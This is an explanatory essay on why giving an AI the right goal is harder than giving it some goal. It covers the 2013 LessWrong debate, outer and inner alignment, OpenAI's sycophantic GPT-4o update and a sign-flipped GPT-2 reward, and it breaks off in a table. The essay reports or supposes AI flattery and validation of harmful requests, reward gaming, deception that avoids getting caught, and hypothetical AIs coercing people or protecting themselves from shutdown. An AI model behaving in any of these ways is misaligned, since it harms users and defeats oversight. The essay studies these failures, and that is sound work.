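# Why getting an AI to optimise the right target is much harder than getting it to optimise some target

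## The claim and the dispute it came from

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems bring about what their makers want. It rests on a distinction between how well a system reaches goals and which goals it reaches. Even a very simple program can be good at reaching a goal that its maker didn't want. Suppose a programmer writes software that plays tennis with a mechanical racket. The software correctly calculates from Newton's laws where each ball will go, but on the first run the racket avoids every ball because the programmer has entered one instruction the wrong way round. Better physics would only make the racket avoid the ball more reliably.

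A commenter offered this example in a long argument that began on the website LessWrong in 2013, over whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to do what people meant. Rob Bensinger, a regular writer on the site, stated the underlying claim in the same argument. He wrote that getting an AI to optimise for something is relatively easy, and "what's hard is getting one to care about the right something." An AI that is good at reaching goals must have some goal, but its competence doesn't ensure that the goal is the one its makers wanted.

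Giving an AI the right goal is trivially at least as hard as giving it some goal, because any method that does the first also does the second. People dispute how much harder it is, and whether much of the extra difficulty remains once the AI is capable enough to understand its makers.

### The basic terms

A system's target is the outcome its choices tend to bring about, regardless of what anyone called its goal. A system can have a target without having an inner life. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares such a system to a chess program, which "aims" for checkmate in the sense that its choices and calculations lead towards it.

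Watching a system in one setting may not reveal its target. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined two machines that both paint everything blue. Someone then installs a button that alters human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses the button and stops painting, while the other ignores it and carries on. An observer would have described the two machines identically before the button existed, but the first was trying to make things look blue to people, while the second simply painted.

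To optimise is to choose, from many possible actions, those that score highest on some measure. Ability, called intelligence in the 2013 texts, is how well a system reaches targets across varied circumstances. Bensinger illustrated it with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A spectator who cannot predict any of Kasparov's moves can still predict, with great confidence, that he will beat an ordinary player. Another commenter objected that if goals are just the outcomes things produce, then volcanoes and protons have goals too. Bensinger accepted this and replied that talking about goals is useful only when a system is too complicated to follow step by step but its end result is still predictable.

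In 2013, "Friendliness", with a capital F, meant having a target that stays good for people even when a very capable system pursues it. The term is misleading because the standard is much higher than ordinary kindness. Several people in the discussion said that humans are not Friendly, because giving a randomly chosen person immense power would probably lead to catastrophe. A can-opener is safe without any grasp of human values. A person is more powerful and needs a better grasp of those values to be equally safe, and on this reasoning a far more powerful AI would need a better grasp still.

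A seed AI is an early system that can improve itself into a far more capable one. Bensinger was concerned with this starting point because he expected dangerous AI to develop this way. Programmers would have to choose the seed's target before anything smarter than them existed to advise them.

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of ability can be combined with almost any target. The usual example is an imagined superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that without malice turns all available resources, including people, into paperclips. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and critics are right that it does not by itself show that a bad target is likely. They point out that one can equally imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to do that. The comparison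 is not quite fair, since rejecting evolution would make the reasoner's predictions worse and a strange target need not.

### The exchange between Kruel and Bensinger

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the community blog LessWrong in 2009, according to TIME (2023), and wrote hundreds of articles there about the dangers of AI. In 2000 he had founded the organisation later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2013 Bensinger defended MIRI's position in a LessWrong post answering Richard Loosemore, who held that an AI too confused to grasp what people meant by an instruction would be too confused to threaten anyone. Bensinger replied that an AI could grasp the meaning perfectly and still have a target that took no account of it. The post drew nearly 500 comments, and Alexander Kruel, a blogger and persistent critic of MIRI who wrote as XiXiDu, took Loosemore's side.

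Kruel posted a ten-step argument concluding that nearly all dangerous AIs would be ones that malicious people had designed to be dangerous. Its central point was one he had made before, which Bensinger quoted back to him. Kruel reasoned that an AI has to care about many things to work at all, including holding accurate beliefs, and that to be a threat it also has to care about devising plans to overpower people without getting caught. If its designers can make it care about all that, he asked, why should it be any harder to make it care about understanding and doing what humans mean?

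This argument is stronger than it may look. If MIRI is right, designers who got thousands of difficult things right would still make a mistake about the one thing that mattered most to them. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain why that one thing would be different from the rest.

Bensinger's explanation began with the sentence about "the right something". He allowed that a self-modifying general AI might be very hard to build, but he thought the difficulty was of another kind, and that meeting one demanding specification does not mean a programmer can meet every other. He also complained that Kruel had changed the subject. As far as he knew, nobody at MIRI had claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. The worry was that understanding them would make no difference to what it did.

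Kruel and Bensinger agreed more than the tone of the thread suggests. Kruel granted that AI would very likely lead to catastrophic events, and that a general AI in the wrong hands would be extremely dangerous. He rejected the idea of a machine that is superhumanly good at everything except doing what its makers meant. He wrote that he and Bensinger would fully agree about the risks if he believed that a seed AI could make itself superhumanly powerful in a very short time, but he did not believe this. He expected a long series of gradually better systems with people involved at every stage, and he pointed out that each generation of software so far had been better than the one before at doing what its users meant. So part of the dispute was about how AI would develop, which no analysis of targets could have settled.

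The exchange was also informal. Bensinger wrote in the thread that he had provoked the discussion partly because disputes about first principles forced him to work out arguments for premises he had not thought about at length. He did not regard it as representative of serious work on Friendliness. In his comment, which is only a few paragraphs long, he asserts much more than he proves.

### What the reply asserts

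Kruel had written that an AI meant to be generally intelligent must work as intended or it won't be generally intelligent. Bensinger objected that "working as intended" conflates three things: the programmers' true preferences, most of which they have never put into words; their stated objective, which is what they say or write that the system is for; and the code, which can differ from either. In the tennis example, the code doesn't match the stated objective. If the instruction had been right, the racket might have returned every ball hard enough to injure the other player. The code would then have matched the stated objective, but neither would have matched what the programmer wanted.

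Engineers knew about this ambiguity long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the first definition of the IBM expression *working as designed* is "in conformance to a wrong or inappropriate specification". The entry also lists the phrase's use as a bogus reason for rejecting a criticism.

Bensinger next asserts that a device can fail in some respects while working well in others. He even said that every failure in human history to work as intended has involved at least some of the intended properties coming about. That is surely too strong, since plenty of machines have never started, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If a system can ever miss its target with its abilities intact, then Kruel's choice between an AI that works as intended and an AI that is not intelligent leaves out a possibility. The racket that skilfully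 avoids the ball is a small example of that possibility.

The argument depends mostly on the comparative claim that "small errors will tend to kill Friendliness much more easily than intelligence." This is not obvious, because a single wrong character often stops a program from running at all, which destroys its ability along with everything else. Kruel observed that ordinary software tends to fail by crashing or freezing. Bensinger needs a reason why errors that damage ability would be fewer, easier to repair, or less harmful than errors of similar size in the target. The comment contains no such reason, though his post offers three reasons for expecting ability to arrive before Friendliness.

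### Four senses of "harder"

Part of the trouble is that "harder" can mean at least four things, and a task can be hard in one sense but easy in another. A long password takes a lot of information to specify, but a login page rejects a wrong one immediately and the mistake does almost no harm. Specifying which side of the road to drive on takes only one bit of information, but getting it wrong can cause a fatal crash.

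The right target may take more information to specify than an arbitrary one. The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions the traditional argument that alignment is hard. Half of that argument, as the essay presents it, is that human value is complex, so it is difficult to write down what kind of future people want. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) defended the standard thought experiments about AI on similar grounds. He agreed with critics that many of them are highly unrealistic, but found them useful for answering newcomers who suppose that an AI could just follow Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or that morality is only a matter of making people happy.

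One version of this point is weaker now because of how people use AI. Bostrom imagined that a user would need to supply a formal criterion for what counts as a solution to a programming problem. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* calls that a relic, because people can now describe the code they want in ordinary language and a system like Anthropic's Claude will write it, with a good sense of what they meant. This is a strong objection to the idea that somebody must write out the whole target by hand. It is a weaker objection to Bensinger's claim, because a system's response to a plain request still depends on the target its training gave it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* draws a more cautious conclusion from the same development. Current systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and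 helpfulness very early, which may matter for the motivations they end up with. The essay also cites the old slogan that "the genie knows but doesn't care", and concedes that a system can know what such a concept means without being motivated by it.

Errors in the target may also meet weaker feedback. If the tennis software miscalculated trajectories, the ball would turn up somewhere other than predicted, and that difference could guide a correction. Software that avoids the ball predicts its path correctly every time, so only a person who knows what the racket is for can see that anything is wrong. In tennis, that person sees it within a minute. Kruel expected AI developers to notice dangerous tendencies in much the same way, because a system that had them would get in its makers' way well before it was powerful enough to deceive them. An early commenter on Bensinger's post predicted the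 reverse, warning that many flawed designs would appear to work well as long as the AI was less capable than a human. The reassuring evidence would then come from the period when the flaw could do little harm.

Errors in the target may also do more damage. *But exactly how complex and fragile* uses "fragility" for this half of the traditional argument, which holds that if the description of a good future is slightly wrong, most futures that fit it will be worthless. The usual example comes from Yudkowsky, who in 2009 described an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would give people the same best day over and over. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the example but says the outcome is not plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else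 right could almost surely prevent it. So the example illustrates how much harm a small error might do, but it is poor evidence about which errors people will make. The damage also grows with the AI's ability. The misdirected racket loses a few points, whereas *The Problem*, a later statement of the case written to inform policy, describes building superintelligent AIs with the wrong goals as lethally dangerous.

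Finally, people may spend less effort on getting the target right, which would delay a solution without showing that the problem is difficult in itself. Bensinger thought in 2013 that far more people were working on general AI than on Friendliness. Yet *Creating Friendly AI*, an early design text from the institute that became MIRI, expected Friendliness to require little programming effort compared with creating AI at all. It also expected more computing power to make AI easier to build relative to Friendly AI. By 2022, TIME reported, Yudkowsky had admitted defeat and put humanity's chances of survival at zero. He had worked on the problem for two decades, but one institute's failure is weak evidence of how hard the problem would be for a field that put as much effort into it as into making AI more capable.

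## What people want, what they write down, and what the system learns

Bensinger's three layers (the programmers' true preferences, their stated objective and the code) suit a program whose code specifies its goal. Developers of current AI systems instead describe in writing how they would like a system to behave, choose the examples and scores that will train it, and then have to find out from its behaviour what goal it has learned. The chain therefore has five parts: true preferences, stated objective, training signal, learned goal and behaviour.

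In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model had learned behaviour that OpenAI did not intend. It was sycophantic, which means that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

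### From preferences to a document

In *Intended goal*, Yudkowsky (2015) defines an intended goal as the intuitive intention in a programmer's mind when giving an AI a formal instruction, which may exist before the programmer has words for it. His example is a programmer who wants worthwhile happiness but encodes a function that scores highest when molecular smiley faces fill the universe. The programmer would have had no reason to rule out smiley faces, because nobody would have thought of wanting them.

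Ordinary requests leave out nearly as much. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, gives the example of a robot asked to move a mug from one place to another. The person asking also wants the robot to finish within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything near it. People rarely say so, because another person would take it for granted.

A company with hundreds of millions of users also has to deal with conflicting preferences. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that one default personality could not capture every preference of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It wanted ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, but acknowledged that each of these qualities could have unintended side effects. The qualities can also conflict within a single conversation. If someone proudly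 describes a bad business plan, a mainly supportive assistant would reply differently from a mainly useful one. Even one person's wishes may not be consistent. A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out that people who talk about a programmer's true intentions assume those intentions are coherent enough for an AI to follow. Whoever writes the document has to settle some of these conflicts and will leave others for the system to settle case by case.

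OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which sets out in ordinary language how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its comparable document for Claude a constitution. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first account of the update links to the relevant passage in the edition of 11 April 2025, so the rule was in writing about two weeks before the update.

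The stated objective was therefore right on the point that mattered. OpenAI had written it in plain English, in a public document that anyone could check. The trouble arose at a later stage, which far fewer people could inspect. This is relevant to the suggestion that people no longer have a problem specifying goals because they can now use plain language.

### From the document to a training signal

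OpenAI starts with a base model trained on a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and training adjusts the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely.

OpenAI can't use the Model Spec directly in this last stage, because reinforcement learning needs scores. The company has to find signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users, and decide how much weight to give each one. It calls this a difficult question and says every signal has its quirks.

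Rudner and Toner explain that the difficulty is general because machine learning usually requires developers to write down an objective function, a mathematical expression of how well the system is doing, and this is only a simplified proxy for what they want. Predicting the next word of a text turned out to be a powerful, though imperfect, proxy for giving sensible answers. Other proxies are worse. Amazon wanted a tool that would identify strong job applicants, but it trained the tool on the CVs of people it had hired. The tool therefore learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires, and it gave lower ratings to CVs that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

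*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, an essay about AI that would learn somewhat like a brain, imagines that someone has written a 700-page book on how an AI should act ethically. Nobody knows how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward, so researchers settle for something they can score. Using human judges avoids part of this difficulty. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of videos and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and a simulated robot learned the movement from hundreds of these judgements without anyone having to define a backflip. But the essay warns that human judgements are expensive to collect, and that people can't always tell whether an AI is doing the right thing, or for the right reasons. It is much harder to judge advice about a marriage from a few paragraphs in a chat window than to judge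 a backflip from a video.

OpenAI's April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

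An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while a signal based on user approval gives the frank answer 4 and the flattering answer 9. If approval counts for a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores 7 and the flattering answer 6. Suppose a second change adds another signal that gives the same scores as the approval signal and also counts for a quarter, leaving the primary signal with half. The frank answer now scores 6 and the flattering answer 7, so training pushes the model towards flattery. Either change alone would have left the frank answer ahead, so a developer who tested them separately would have found nothing wrong.

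OpenAI's diagnosis is tentative. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, it blamed several changes and called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Even so, a thumbs-up fairly clearly misses how useful an answer proves later, because it records only that someone liked the answer soon after reading it. OpenAI said people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and the value of such advice may become clear only much later.

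### From the signal to a learned goal

Training produces a network of adjusted numbers, none of which is a statement of a goal. The rewards don't fully determine a goal either. As the essay on brain-like AI explains, many different ways of valuing plans can agree with every reward a system has received and still disagree about situations it hasn't met. For example, developers may intend to penalise lying, but they can penalise only the lies they catch, so the record of penalties fits a system that avoids getting caught as well as it fits one that avoids lying. A system that valued reward itself would fit any history of rewards, though that leaves open how likely such a system is.

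The updated GPT-4o may have been pursuing its users' approval, or it may have picked up a habit of praising and agreeing that served no further end. If a user sincerely asked for harsh criticism, a system pursuing approval would give it, while one with the habit would keep praising. OpenAI left the question open in both of its accounts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, but no one has shown that the model had such a clear target.

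*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* makes a similar distinction with an imagined AI that tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens to their troubles during training. In one version, the AI pursues a concept of happiness that matches its makers' concept only while it is weak. Once it is more capable, it locks each person in a well-defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. In the other version, the AI never had happiness as a target. It had a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance out into kind behaviour during training. As it becomes more capable, the balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that involve little happiness. The essay argues that these failures need different solutions. To prevent the first, developers would have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, while the second would require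 getting the AI to pursue one particular concept at all.

A commenter replied that the difference is only one of degree, since the AI has the wrong goal in both stories. That is true, and the boundary is probably blurred in real systems, but the distinction still matters in practice. Better examples of happiness could help an AI whose concept of it is slightly wrong, but might do nothing for an AI that was never using the concept.

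Hardly anyone can notice an error at this link. A reader can object to a sentence in the Model Spec, and an engineer can look up the weight of a reward signal, but for now developers mostly infer a learned goal from the system's behaviour. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network represents internally, may eventually let people inspect the goal directly.

### What the tests missed

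Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and other areas, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy.

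The A/B tests had a further weakness. OpenAI uses them to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. It had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, so it was partly testing the model on what it had trained the model to produce. A good result could not show whether the approval was deserved.

Expert testers came closer to finding the fault. OpenAI asks them to talk with each new model, and some said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But OpenAI describes these testers as having internalised the Model Spec, so they were in effect comparing the model's behaviour with the stated objective, while the A/B tests compared it with another proxy. OpenAI followed the favourable test results despite the testers'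 vague unease, and later said that this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example of someone pretending to have an eating disorder who asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

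This is roughly what Kruel predicted in 2013. The developers noticed a fault in the target within days, and they could undo it because they still had the old model and nothing stopped them from switching back. But the fault had passed all the formal checks and reached the public. Rudner and Toner had warned that the specification problems of most concern to policymakers are those that don't show up in testing and appear only at large scale or over a long time. One of their examples is the recommendation systems of platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. The companies trained these systems to keep people engaged, and the systems appear to have learned to serve disinformation or extremist content to some of the people who found it engaging. The fault in GPT-4o was easier to spot because it appeared suddenly in a product with a huge number of users. A slow drift towards agreeableness over a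 year of updates might have drawn far fewer complaints.

OpenAI also measured adherence to its own document unevenly. It had extensive tests for the instruction hierarchy, which governs whose instructions take priority, and for safety matters such as privacy and disallowed content, but it was less confident about the rest. After the rollback, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

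A test for sycophancy covers one known way of missing the target, but a general measure would have to capture the whole gap between what people mean and what a system does. As of July 2026, there was still no agreed way to measure that gap, according to *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which compares AI systems to a genie that must obey a wish whether or not it is wise. The proposed name plays on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how far an income distribution is from perfect equality.

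### Other names for the same gaps

Researchers have divided this chain in several ways, and the divisions don't match exactly. Rudner and Toner use three terms from a 2018 article by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of an objective that fully matches what the designer wants. The design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is running. For the mug-moving robot, the design specification might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or putting the mug in the wrong place. A robot could score well on this formula and still spill the coffee, and the revealed specification would then show what the formula had left out.

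The terms outer alignment and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The paper considers a training process that searches through possible systems and finds one that itself pursues an objective. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers intended. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective the resulting system pursues. The essay on brain-like AI uses both terms for a somewhat different design, in which one part of the system outputs rewards and another learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring. There, inner alignment means that the predictions agree with the rewards. The essay warns that most other people use the terms in the 2019 sense.

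In either sense, the GPT-4o update looks mainly like a failure of outer alignment. The combined reward signals favoured agreeable answers, and the model produced them. A commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* proposed that a learned goal has generalised wrongly only if the system performs badly on its training objective in new situations. Under this test, a system that performs well on an objective nobody should have set is a case of misspecification. The commenter put the AI with the opiates in that category, and GPT-4o seems to belong there too.

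| Part of the chain | In the GPT-4o update | Bensinger, 2013 | Specification terms, 2018 | Alignment terms, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences | Help that is good for the people who get it | True preferences | Ideal specification | Designers' intentions |
| Stated objective | The Model Spec, with its rule against sycophancy | Stated objective | No separate term | Usually counted with the intentions |
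| Training signal | Weighted rewards, including thumbs-up data | Code | Design specification | Training objective |
| Learned goal | Unknown, but it led to agreement and flattery | No separate term | No separate term | Objective of the trained system |
| Behaviour | Praise and validation, sometimes harmful | No separate term | Revealed specification | No separate term |

Outer alignment covers both the gap between what people want and what they write down, and the gap between what they write down and what they reward. The essay on brain-like AI says that the designer's intention could be an idea in one programmer's head or the contents of the 700-page book, and that the difference doesn't matter for its purposes. It does matter for GPT-4o, because OpenAI wrote the right rule and then rewarded something else. Bensinger's older distinction between the stated objective and the code identifies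 that mistake more precisely. But his scheme leaves out the learned goal, as do the specification terms, which go straight from what designers build in to what the system does.

### What the learned goal changes

In the tennis program, the programmer could read the code, find the reversed instruction, and correct it. A trained system has no such instruction. Its developers can change the training signal and train it again, but this affects the learned goal only indirectly and may not produce the one they want.

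A correct training signal may also not be enough. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* illustrates this with evolution, which selected primates for leaving descendants. The primates had no concept of genetic fitness, only desires that led to offspring in the environment where they evolved. When some of them became clever enough, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy those desires without having offspring. Researchers have produced the same kind of failure on a small scale, with a game-playing agent that learned to head for the right-hand side of a level when its designers wanted it to fetch a coin. In both cases the signal was arguably correct, but the learner acquired a different goal from it. A 2013 programmer who had written the goal correctly would not have had this problem.

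This gap is harder to manage in more capable systems. The essay on brain-like AI argues that intelligence largely consists of coming up with new ideas, and that a system's learned valuations are least reliable for ideas unlike any in its training. A more capable system will consider more plans of that kind. If the argument is right, a trained system's target can become less dependable as its abilities grow, even if the training signal stays the same. This supports Bensinger's comparative claim in a way that his own picture of hand-written code did not.

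But the extra link can also help. The argument from ambiguous rewards doesn't imply that the learned goal must be worse than the signal. If many goals fit the same rewards, some of them will be closer to what the developers wanted than the rewards were. For example, training might give a language model the goal of being honestly helpful, a concept it learned from human writing, rather than the goal of satisfying its raters' quirks. One later commenter objected that the 2013 argument assumes a hand-coded goal and so does not apply to language models. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and claims that in 2026 people can convey their meaning and their actual preferences to a computer, which they could not do ten years earlier.

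The evidence that AI systems understand people's preferences is much better than the evidence that they act on them, a distinction Bensinger drew in 2013. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* applies this distinction to trained systems. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count as making them happy, but rewarding an AI for making people happy could still leave it with a different target. The updated GPT-4o flattered people even though it could almost certainly have given a good definition of sycophancy.

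Training a system to do what its makers mean is an obvious remedy that still requires somebody to turn "do what we mean" into a signal, as the essay on brain-like AI points out. In its hypothetical example, a person presses a reward button whenever the AI has done what they meant, and the AI learns to torture people unless they press it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button is a very mild version of this. After OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, the model learned to flatter users.

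OpenAI's emergency repair is some evidence for the optimists, though. The company rewrote the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, so it evidently expected that written instructions could counteract much of what the model had learned from the rewards. But it began the full rollback the next day.

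## How an AI can miss its target and keep its abilities

After a GPT-4o update, ChatGPT flattered its users, though the updated model had done well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics and coding. Its target had gone wrong, but its abilities were apparently as good as before. This was a mild case. In 2013 Kruel argued that severe cases would be very unlikely, because a fault bad enough to make an AI ruin everything its makers cared about would also make it too broken to succeed.

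### Kruel's argument from broken software

Kruel wrote that existing narrow software generally harms its own functioning when it fails. A self-driving car that fails at driving, for example, will stop or crash. As he understood it, the general AI that MIRI feared would fail completely at its purpose while everything else about it worked superhumanly well, including its ability to improve itself and deceive its makers. He likened this to a self-driving car that protects itself perfectly in a crash but somehow runs over as many people as possible.

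Kruel also argued that to take over the world, an AI would have to solve many hard problems. If it did so in pursuit of a stupid goal, the goal would be the only thing it had got wrong. He asked whether people were really more likely to build such an AI than one that fails at its stupid goal because it does other stupid things too.

To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose designers must get 100 things right to make an AI formidable, and must also get its target right, with a 99 per cent chance of success at each. If success at one task doesn't affect the chance of success at another, they have about a 37 per cent chance of getting all 100 right, and about one formidable AI in every hundred has the wrong target. In practice the proportion would probably be even lower, because designers who can get 100 hard things right are likely to be careful, and the tests that exposed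 their other errors might expose this one too. But the calculation assumes that getting the target right is the same sort of task as the rest, with similar odds and similar tests, which Bensinger denied.

Kruel made the same argument about another commenter's example, a phone's autocorrect that supposedly changed "meditating" into something obscene. He accepted that current products make errors like this, but asked how a seed AI that kept making them could become superhumanly powerful. He argued that it would surely make similar errors in the problems it had to solve to overpower people. If its designers had fixed those errors, he asked how they could have failed to fix the one that made it try to overpower people.

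### Loosemore's comment

Loosemore similarly objected to an imaginary AI whose inventors had defined it as wildly incoherent in one area and brilliant in all the others. In a 2013 comment, he denied having argued that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous.

Loosemore's example was an AI with the goal "make humans happy" that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, even though every person on the planet tells it this would not make them happy. He thought the AI could do this only if it missed some obvious things about happiness: that people get a say in it, that it comes in degrees, and that they may be unsure about it or not want too much of it. A huge amount of human writing deals with these complications, and he considered an AI that could not grasp them unintelligent in every practical sense. Yet the same AI is supposed to handle equally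 subtle matters when people try to unplug it. He asked why anyone would expect it to pass those other tests while "flunking the first test like a village idiot", and he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who did.

Loosemore developed this complaint in a paper the following year, and Sotala partly agreed in his reply. He accepted that an AI that interpreted human goals so literally would have failed its tests much earlier, and that nobody can directly hard-wire a sentence like "maximize human happiness" into an AI.

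Loosemore is right that understanding people is mostly one ability. The knowledge that lets someone comfort a grieving friend would also help them con people, and a machine without it would be bad at both. The drip scenario would be a poor one if it required the AI to be mistaken about what people want.

### What a false belief spoils and a wrong target doesn't

Some of Kruel's evidence is weaker than it looks. One critic pointed out that a spreadsheet with a tiny arithmetic error keeps running and gives wrong answers. Users also notice crashes more easily than any other failure, so they probably overestimate the share of software failures that are crashes.

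But the main reply is that Kruel and Loosemore use "mistake" both for an error in a program's model of the world and for people's false belief about the program, when it isn't doing what they thought they had told it to do. The commenter came up with the misdirected tennis racket to separate these two meanings.

The racket software has to predict where the ball will go, choose where the racket should be, and move it there. Suppose the programmer enters the wrong value for gravity. The software's predictions will be wrong, so the racket will miss balls it is supposed to hit. If its job were to avoid the ball, the same error would sometimes cause it to get hit. The wrong value makes the software worse at any goal that depends on it.

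With the reversed instruction, by contrast, the software has the wrong target, but all its calculations still succeed. It correctly predicts where the ball will land and uses the prediction to work out a position well away from that spot.

The same distinction applies to the dopamine drip. Suppose the AI's target is a certain chemical state in human brains, which its makers thought was a good description of happiness. The AI can know that people object to the drip and don't regard it as happiness. It can predict what they will do to stop it, and plan accordingly. None of this knowledge conflicts with the target, which doesn't include consent. In Loosemore's terms, the AI would pass the first test if someone gave it as a test of understanding.

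*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answers a later version of Loosemore's complaint, in which the AI supposedly goes ahead because it treats its conclusions as infallible. The post replies that the AI doesn't need such confidence. Even if it revised its beliefs on seeing how unhappy people are just before it forces happiness on them, its actions would hardly change. *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot* argues similarly that outside observers can't infer from an AI's bizarre motivations that it is incompetent or unable to understand human reasoning.

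Bensinger applied this reasoning to the autocorrect example. Turning "meditating" into an obscenity is a mistake only to someone who cares what the writer meant. If a machine's basic goal were to produce whatever today's autocorrect produces, it would have no reason to improve the software, since better corrections would violate the goal. People would find this silly, but that would not give the machine a reason to change.

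Bensinger argues that an AI could develop these abilities even with the wrong target, because being able to handle many kinds of situation is useful for nearly every goal, while being Friendly is useful for hardly any. If an attempt at Friendly AI gets the goal slightly wrong, the AI is therefore more likely to keep its intelligence than its Friendliness.

Kruel doubted that an AI would gain useful abilities so easily. He thought it would need to know what counts as success at improving itself, protecting itself and gathering resources, and that these aims were at least as vague as "being better at mathematics than Terence Tao". He imagined asking an AI to create "qucks", a word with no meaning. However powerful its methods, the AI could do nothing until someone defined a quck. One commenter answered that nobody has to give an AI the separate goal of becoming more intelligent. If it is trying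 to make paperclips and finds that a better model of the world leads to more paperclips, it will try to improve its model.

Kruel is right about qucks, because a target too vague to rank any outcome above another would leave an AI with nothing to aim at. But a wrong target can be as definite as the right one, and is often more so. For example, the level of dopamine in someone's brain is much easier to measure than whether their life is going well.

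A wrong target can sometimes damage an AI's abilities as badly as a false belief, though. A participant in the discussion described an AI rewarded by a signal inside its own hardware. It learns to set the signal directly, then interferes with deeper and deeper parts of the machine until the machine stops working. Another participant replied that the AI would have to stay switched on to keep the signal high, so it would protect its hardware, including from people. The outcome depends on whether the AI values a high reading once or for as long as possible.

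The reply therefore answers Loosemore's challenge only in principle. In the racket software, the physics and the instructions are on separate lines, so an error in one could easily leave the other intact. In a neural network, the same numbers determine both what the system can do and what it tends to do, so a fault in training might easily damage both. Only experiments could show whether such a fault must damage both.

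### A reward with its sign reversed

The closest real equivalent of the racket happened by accident at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a way that people would like. In one task, the continuations were meant to be positive and happy. Human labellers compared samples of the model's writing, a second network learned to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2 to produce text with a high predicted rating. After training with about 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's text to the original model's more than four times in five.

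A model trained only for high ratings may drift into strange text that the second network happens to overrate. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

total reward = predicted rating − β × drift

Drift measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the trained model is to write a piece of text than the original model was, and β sets the weight of the penalty for it. The original GPT-2 would hardly ever have written gibberish, so a model that starts writing it gets a large penalty, which keeps the text fluent.

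One night a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't print the faulty code, but the remark makes sense if the first reversal applied to the total. Reversing the total turns the penalty into a bonus, so the model scores highest by moving as far as possible from ordinary English. Reversing the sign of the penalty alone then turns the bonus back into a penalty. The invented scores below, with β set to 1, show the effect.

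| Text the model might write | Predicted rating | Drift | Total as intended | Total reversed | Total and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
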